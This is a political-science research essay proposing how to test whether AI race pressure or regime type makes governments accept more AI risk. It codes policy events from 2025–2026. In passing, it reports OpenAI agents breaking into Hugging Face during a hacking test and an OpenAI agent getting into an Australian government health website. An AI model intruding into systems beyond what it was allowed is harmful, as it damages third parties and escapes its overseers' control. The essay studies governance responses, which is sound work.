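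Abiri shows that talk of an AI race is useful to people who dislike regulation. He spends most of his article arguing that deregulation would not make a country safer, partly because any lead would soon disappear. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Even if he is right, officials may sincerely believe that deregulation would make their country safer. The shrinking gap could also frighten them, because their rival is catching up.

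The opposing view is that many officials mean what they say. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, oppose racing but take seriously the fear that the first country to build AI far beyond human ability could dominate the world. That prospect alone might start an arms race between states that would rather avoid one. They note that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. The commission has no AI products to protect from regulation, so a purely commercial motive is less plausible, although its members may have other reasons to emphasise the Chinese threat.

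Private papers would be the best way to tell sincere fear from a political tactic, as they were in Truman's case. Until they are available, researchers can check whether talk of a race increases after news about the rival or as bills advance at home. Suppose a company mentions China in 20% of its public statements in ordinary weeks, 25% after a Chinese breakthrough and 60% while legislators are debating AI rules. This pattern suggests a tactic, but a company that sincerely feared China would also speak up when a law threatened to slow its own work.

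Comparing objections to different kinds of rules would be more revealing. Someone who fears losing the AI race to China should object to a rule that delays the training of new systems, but has little reason to mention China when opposing a rule that only requires labels on AI-made pictures. Citing China against both rules would suggest that it is a convenient excuse. A company's decision to give up profitable sales to keep technology from a rival would also be stronger evidence of concern than its public statements.

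Race language can create the pressure it describes, whether or not it is sincere. In the earlier example of the security dilemma, a state should hold back only if it is at least 67% sure that its rival will too. Suppose Chinese leaders are 75% sure that the United States will hold back, but then a speech about the race, meant to defeat a bill in Congress, lowers their confidence to 60%. They now have reason to race, even if the speaker never cared what China was doing. If American officials then cite China's response as their reason to hurry, they will be citing a real threat that American domestic politics helped to cause.

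Counting mentions of a race is a poor way to measure systemic pressure, and it makes the United States and China hard to compare. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. An absence of race language in Chinese public statements would only weakly support that judgement, because a government that controls the press can keep its fears private.

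## A test for AI: events, predictions and decisive evidence

A researcher can study what elected and unelected governments decided when they received unexpected AI news. Such a study could include leaders who fought their way to power, whose position an experiment can't reproduce. Several such events have occurred since January 2025, and a small team could study them using public documents, adding secret ones as governments release them.

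### What counts as a risk

The outcome should be a government's choice to accept more danger, such as delaying or withdrawing a safety rule, waiving a test, or putting a hazardous system into use in its own army or agencies. Coders can score each government action +1 if it allows more danger than the rules in force the day before, −1 if it allows less, and 0 if it changes nothing or is only a meeting or speech.

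An American example shows why the words "in force" matter. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, alarmed officials, and the administration drafted an order in response. *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) relays press reports that, under the draft, developers would have voluntarily shown the government their most capable models 14 to 90 days before release. *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (Binkley, 2026) reports that the president called off the signing on 21 May because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which allows up to 30 days of access and creates no mandatory licence.

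The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) puts the draft's limit at 90 days, so the final order cut the maximum by two-thirds. The final order allows more risk than the draft but less than the rules in force on 1 June. Rules in force are the better baseline because every government publishes them, while only some leak their drafts. A study that used drafts would make those governments look more reckless.

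| Choice | Date | Score | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States revokes President Biden's AI order | 20 January 2025 | +1 | A new president took office that day |
| Japan plans a working group on Mythos | 24 April 2026 | 0 | It may lead to rules later |
| United States calls off the signing of a new order | 21 May 2026 | 0 | The draft was never in force |
| United States signs a weaker order | 2 June 2026 | −1 | Developers may decline to take part |
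| United States bars foreigners from using Mythos-class models | June 2026 | −1 | The motive may be rivalry as well as safety |
| European Union postpones duties for "high-risk" AI | July 2026 | +1 | The technical standards were not ready |
| Australia announces mandatory rules | 10 November 2026 | 0 | It becomes −1 if parliament passes them |

The June restriction is hard to interpret. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman describes how the government used export controls to keep every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, away from the models. In *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*, Crosman (2026) reports that officials cited the risk of users getting around the models' safeguards, a risk Anthropic considered minimal. The order reduced one danger, but a government that cared only about staying ahead of China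 might also have issued it.

The study should report rules for the most capable models separately, because a single total would combine different kinds of risk, as the European delay shows. According to TechRadar's *Regulated industries are already ahead of the AI Act*, an opinion piece by an executive at an AI company, the postponed duties cover systems that score credit or screen job applicants. Delaying those duties may harm people, but it poses a different kind of risk from waiving a test on a model that can hack into power stations.

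Coders can start with AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies with short summaries. AGORA's entry for Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), includes a note that a second editor has yet to check the summary, so coders should also read the original texts. Two people should score each choice separately, with the country's name and the date removed where possible.

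### Separating governments from companies

The outcome should exclude decisions by companies. When Anthropic limits access to a model or OpenAI pauses training, the company is responding partly to customers, investors and competitors in its own country.

Commercial competition can also influence a government's choices. The president gave rivalry with China as his reason for the May cancellation, but Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that the president's change of heart reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The president's explanation also doesn't fit the systemic account neatly. In the simplest race model described earlier, a state with a larger lead can take more safety precautions, whereas he treated the lead as a reason to avoid new checks. He may have thought the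 lead was fragile. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* quotes him in July warning against restrictions that would mean "we come in second to China".

One way to separate rivalry from commerce as causes is to compare governments that have large AI developers to protect with governments that don't. Suppose that after a Chinese breakthrough the first group withdraws three rules on average and the second withdraws one. If both groups are equally afraid of China, rivalry explains one withdrawal and commerce could explain the other two. The comparison works least well for the two main rivals, because they are also home to the largest developers.

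Military use offers a cleaner test because the government may want more risk than the company does. The Greek newspaper To Vima's *Τι είναι και τι θέλει το Mythos* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth repeatedly pressed Anthropic to lift all its limits on use by the armed forces. Anthropic resisted this demand, so its wish for profit can't easily explain it. The demand scores 0, and a hazardous deployment that followed it would score +1.

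### Which governments to compare

Because the United States and China differ in so many ways besides how they are governed, the sample needs other governments.

| Government | Who can restrain the leader | Position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Congress, courts and voters | Home to most of the leading developers |
| China | Almost nobody outside Xi Jinping's control | The closest rival |
| European Union | 27 governments and an elected parliament | Mostly American allies |
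| United Kingdom | Parliament and cabinet | American ally with early access to Mythos |
| Japan and South Korea | Parliaments and courts | American allies close to China |
| India | Parliament, courts and voters | Disputed border with China and no nuclear protector |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Mainly the ruling families | American partners that want American chips |

The Gulf monarchies are important because without them China would be the only government in the sample whose leader faces few institutional checks. They make a useful contrast with South Korea, which also relies on American technology and protection. But the comparison would fail if the event were a Chinese AI breakthrough, because Seoul has more reason than Abu Dhabi to fear China. It works better for an AI accident, which could hurt either country.

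A breakthrough also affects the two main rivals in opposite ways. When a Chinese company catches up, American officials have a new reason to worry and Chinese officials have a new reason to relax. Comparing their reactions to the same event would therefore confuse the effect of regime type with the effect of a rival's advance. A better test would compare the American reaction to a Chinese success with the Chinese reaction to an American one, even if the two events are more than a year apart.

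### DeepSeek-R1 and a new president

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) released its R1 model and claimed that it performed as well as OpenAI's o1. For the United States, this was a sudden advance by a rival. On the same day, Donald Trump took office and revoked Biden's AI order (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025), which had required developers of the most capable models to share their safety test results with the government before release.

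R1 almost certainly did not cause the revocation of the safety rule. Trump's party had promised the revocation in its 2024 platform, and most American investors did not react to R1 until 27 January, when technology shares fell sharply. A simple before-and-after comparison would still appear to support the systemic account, because the rule was withdrawn immediately after a rival's breakthrough.

Dropping the revocation from the data doesn't solve the problem, because every later American decision came from a new president who also knew about R1. In symbols,

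American change = effect of R1 + effect of the new president.

A researcher can estimate the first term from governments that received the same news while each kept the same leader. The United Kingdom, Japan and India qualify. South Korea doesn't, because its parliament had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol in December 2024.

Suppose the United States withdraws five safety rules in the following six months and the comparison governments withdraw one each. If R1 had the same effect everywhere, the new president accounts for the other four US withdrawals. But R1 threatened America's lead more than anyone else's, so its effect there was probably larger. If it was three times as large, R1 accounts for three withdrawals and the president for two. The president's effect falls to zero only if R1's effect was five times as large in the United States as in the other countries. Reporting this threshold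 is more honest than choosing one figure.

The two presidents can also be compared without relying on R1. Biden signed his order in October 2023, when China was already America's main rival, and his successor revoked it 15 months later under the same constitution. Like the close elections, this reversal counts against the strongest version of the systemic account but doesn't show a regime effect.

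#### How China reacted to its own success

Chinese policy before and after R1 gives the systemic account some support. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) describes a cycle that began in 2017. When China's leaders feel technologically weak, they use technology to promote growth, and when they feel strong, they tighten control. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, China gave its companies more regulatory flexibility so that they could catch up. After R1, China's leaders promised new AI laws.

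This comparison is valuable because it follows a single state whose system of rule changed little. But the control that Singer and Sheehan describe is largely ideological, and a rule against criticising the Communist Party does not stop an AI system from causing an accident. Economic conditions also changed, so fear of the United States was not the only influence. After R1, officials also encouraged local governments to put AI into critical infrastructure faster, which could score +1.

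Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, add that China launched a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes in February 2025. It seemed designed mainly to represent China abroad and advise the government, and did not appear set up to test advanced models itself. A coder who relied on the organization's name would record more caution than its work justified.

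### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos in early April 2026, and governments responded within days. The UK government published a letter on 15 April saying its testers had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any they had assessed before, according to CNA's *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. The Croatian magazine Bug's *Uzbuna među europskim i svjetskim regulatorima zbog Anthropica* describes emergency meetings with banks in the United States and South Korea. India's ministries also met. Japan's financial services minister announced a working group with the industry, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Set up Panel to Address Risks from Claude Mythos*.

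All these governments worried that criminals or enemies would use the model against their banks. None of them was reacting to a rival's lead, since an American company had built Mythos and most of them were American allies. Their caution is therefore evidence about a shared danger and doesn't prove that a rival's leap makes democracies more careful.

For China, Mythos was a major advance by a rival, and it is useful to study because Xi was in power both before and after it. To Vima reported in late April that Beijing had said nothing in public. By August, Chinese officials feared that the United States could use such models as weapons and asked why Anthropic was denying China access, according to unnamed people who spoke to The Business Times. If those sources are right, Mythos raised the pressure that China's leaders felt.

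It is less clear what China did next. If Singer and Sheehan's cycle still holds, a government that felt behind should have relaxed its rules. Yet *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reported in September that officials were writing rules to keep users in charge of decisions by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. If those rules turn out to be stricter than the ones in force in March, they would count against both the simplest systemic prediction and the idea that an unconstrained ruler responds to fear with recklessness. But China had published a safety framework in 2024 and expanded it in 2025, so the new rules may only continue earlier work. They also might not apply to the army.

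### The Hugging Face breach and GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. The breach made people afraid of AI systems themselves and did not show that any country had pulled ahead in AI. It is therefore a poor test of how governments respond to rivals, but a good one for comparing regimes, because the danger was similar everywhere.

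The early response was weak. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026), drawing on the New York Times, found in late September that most governments were still debating and drafting. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that British ministers could not agree on how far new rules should go. In the United States, the president preferred voluntary commitments.

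Australia went further than this, planning a regulator, independent evaluations and compulsory incident reports, which Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes. The government announced these plans on 10 November, the day it published recommendations from a review of another incident, in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website. Australia was therefore responding to an intrusion into its own systems, and a researcher should not attribute its whole response to the July breach.

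EU institutions began working on the European postponement well before the Hugging Face breach. But the postponement took effect in late July, within two weeks of the news about the breach, so a researcher who compared only those two dates could wrongly conclude that an AI accident made Europe relax its rules.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026, is the least useful of the four events. OpenAI had warned in August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model, so the news arrived in stages. Too much else happened in September. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown on 12 September while urging the United States to keep advanced chips from China. American security agencies had just accused Chinese developers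 of copying American models, and a meeting between Trump and Xi was less than two weeks away. A Chinese decision that autumn could be a reaction to any of these events.

The slowdown debate shows why researchers need evidence that a government saw a setback, or any other event, as a fall in threat before they treat it as one. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes a China Daily article that called the proposal an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance", even though a researcher might expect an American pause to make China feel safer. Trump dismissed calls to slow down, and *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that he saw leadership in AI as a contest with China.

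### What each account predicts

In this table, an exposed government is one that the rival could harm or overtake. "Loosen" means to accept more danger, and "tighten" means to accept less.

| Event | Systemic account | Regime account | Counts against the systemic account | Counts against the regime account | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's leap | Exposed governments loosen, however they are ruled | Unconstrained governments take more risks than equally exposed constrained ones | Exposed governments feel more threatened but do not loosen | Constrained governments take as many risks as unconstrained ones | All loosen, and unconstrained ones still take more risks |
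| A rival's setback | Exposed governments tighten | Unconstrained governments still take more risks | Governments feel safer but do not tighten | Both kinds take equal risks once the threat falls | All tighten, but a gap remains |
| A shared accident | Governments in a close race tighten less than others | Constrained governments tighten more | Racing governments tighten as much as others | Unconstrained governments tighten as much as constrained ones | A constrained government outside the race tightens |
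| A new leader under the same institutions and threat | Little change | Little change due to regime type | A large change | No result, because the regime is the same | Little change |
| Stronger constraints on the same leader under the same threat | Little change | The leader takes fewer risks | A large fall in risk-taking | No fall, although the constraints really bind | A small fall |
| A verified agreement between rivals | All parties tighten | Unconstrained parties tighten less, or cheat | Parties loosen although they can see their rivals holding back | Unconstrained parties comply as fully as constrained ones | All tighten, unconstrained ones by less |

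Many plausible results fit both accounts. Australia's plans do, because Australia has an elected government and is not racing to build the most advanced AI. Strict new rules would be more informative in the United States, which is in the race, or in a Gulf monarchy, where no elected legislature can force the ruler to act.

To test the override claim, researchers would check whether the gap between regimes is narrower after a rival's leap than after a setback.

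#### A change in constraints

The American elections of November 2026 nearly match the case in the fifth row, because Democrats won both houses of Congress while the president and the main foreign rival stayed the same. If the regime account is right, the administration should waive fewer tests once a hostile Congress can investigate it.

The change was not random, however. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) notes that candidates of both parties campaigned on worries about AI, including lost jobs and children's safety. The same public mood could make the president more careful even if Congress did nothing. A new law would also be a poor measure of his willingness to take risks, because Congress might pass it over his veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, points out that an override would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.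 Waivers by federal agencies are a better measure, since the president controls them more directly.

Wiblin also reports that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. The president nevertheless opposes binding rules. This is weak evidence that accountability to voters has little effect on policy, because the constitution bars him from running again and he has less to fear from voters than a first-term president would.

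#### No verified agreement yet

By late November 2026, the last row of the table had no case. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) uses the American name for it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which also promise a channel for reporting incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions a way for either government to check what the other is doing.

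Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would include sharing good practice for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary: Must Be Clear-Eyed On U.S. Vs China Competition*. He later said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such commitment in any written statement from the meeting. A promise like that gives neither side a reason to feel safer, so researchers can't use it to test whether states take more care when they are under less pressure.

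Governments tend to sign agreements they already mean to keep, so even if an agreement were verified, researchers would have to compare each party's behaviour with its plans from before the talks.

### How little a few events can show

Suppose a study covers six events, and all six turn out as the systemic account predicts. If the account were worthless and each event were equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be

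(1/2)^6 = 1/64, or about 0.016.

That would be fairly strong evidence. But the calculation assumes that the six events are independent, and AI events tend to come in clusters. The same companies cause them, the same officials respond, and the response to one affects the response to the next. If the six events contain only as much information as two independent ones, the chance is

(1/2)^2 = 1/4.

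A result that could occur by luck one time in four is not decisive, and it takes little overlap between events to weaken the evidence that much. If the events' outcomes have a correlation of 0.4, the correction used earlier for overlapping pairs of states reduces six events to the equivalent of 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.4), or two, independent events.

Even if the four events described here were independent, they would give a chance of 1 in 16. They are not independent, because Mythos, the Hugging Face breach and Astra fell within five months and involved two American companies.

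A small study can also easily miss a real effect. If the systemic account correctly predicts 80% of events, it has a 26% chance (0.8^6) of getting all six right. With even one wrong prediction, the result would miss the usual 5% standard, because luck alone would do at least as well 11% of the time. With 12 independent events, the account could be wrong twice and still meet that standard, but it would have only a 56% chance of doing that well.

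Adding governments to the sample does more to help test the effect of regime type than the effect of pressure. The sample has nine governments if the European Union counts as one, and three of them, China and the two Gulf monarchies, are unconstrained. If regime type made no difference, the chance that these three would react most strongly to an accident would be 1 in 84, because there are 84 ways to choose three governments from nine. If the Gulf monarchies copy each other and count as one, the chance is 1 in 28. But Mythos is a single event, and something else that happened in April 2026 could have caused all nine governments' reactions.

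### The records that would help most

Three kinds of record would do more to explain these governments' choices than another dozen press reports.

| Record | What it would show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deliberations, including drafts and intelligence estimates | Whether leaders discussed the rival, company profits or votes | Presidents' and prime ministers' offices, security agencies, and the Communist Party leadership in Beijing |
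| Test results and waivers | Which tests officials skipped, when, and on whose authority | The US National Security Agency, Britain's AI Security Institute, armed forces and developers |
| Incident reports | Whether officials knew of a danger before they accepted it | Developers, American states and national cyber agencies |

Waivers would be the most valuable evidence, because they record risk-taking directly. Under the American order of June 2026, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough to need special treatment. Researchers should be able to find out how many days of access each developer gave the government. If the average fell from 28 days to 10 after a Chinese breakthrough, that would be much better evidence than a speech about winning the race. Since the scheme is voluntary, researchers would also need to know whether the government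 or the company had shortened the review.

Britain may not have equivalent records, because a government can't waive a test that it has no right to demand. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the gaps in British law, including the lack of a statutory power to obtain access to models, of compulsory incident reporting and of a power to stop a dangerous system.

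Incident reports are becoming easier to find in the United States. Tam explains in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that California has required large developers to report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and annual independent audits begin in Illinois in 2028. These reports matter because an action counts as risk-taking only if the actor knew it had a chance of causing serious harm. If a federal agency deployed a system a week after receiving a report that the system had escaped its controls, the agency could not claim it was unaware of the danger.

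Some internal papers may become public sooner than historians are used to. Canada's banking regulator emailed banks' technology chiefs a warning about Mythos in April 2026. *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on the email in July, after it was released under access-to-information rules. The new American Congress can also demand documents. WilmerHale expects legislators to ask whether political or industry pressure influenced decisions to sell advanced chips to China, and the answers could help separate the influence of commerce from that of rivalry.

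China has no comparable route. Researchers could partly compensate by using evidence available from both kinds of government, such as dated regulations, procurement notices and the capabilities of systems their armies display.

### What to register in advance

The team should publish its plan, with a date stamp, before the next event. The plan should fix the following:

1. **Events.** A rival's leap might mean that a model from one country beats every model from the other on three named tests run by an independent evaluator. Two leaps within six months count as one event, so Mythos and Astra would not count separately.
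2. **Surprise.** The team collects monthly forecasts of the next leap from specialists and drops any event that most of them expected within the month.
3. **Fear.** Polls, official statements and, later, internal papers must show that a government felt more threatened before its reaction counts as a response to pressure.
4. **Outcome.** Coders score changes in the rules in force, waivers and state deployments over the next six months, and keep company decisions in a separate file.
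5. **Governments.** The list of governments and the scores for how far each leader is constrained date from before the event.
6. **Refuting results.** The team states which cells of the prediction table would count against each account, and how large a difference between regimes it would treat as important.

It should also register the dates of leadership changes, so that nobody has to decide afterwards whether an event like R1 came too close to an inauguration. The main estimate could exclude governments that change leaders within three months of an event, while keeping them in the data.

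The plan can also cover the new American Congress if the team counts federal waivers for the six months before Congress meets and registers its prediction before January 2027.
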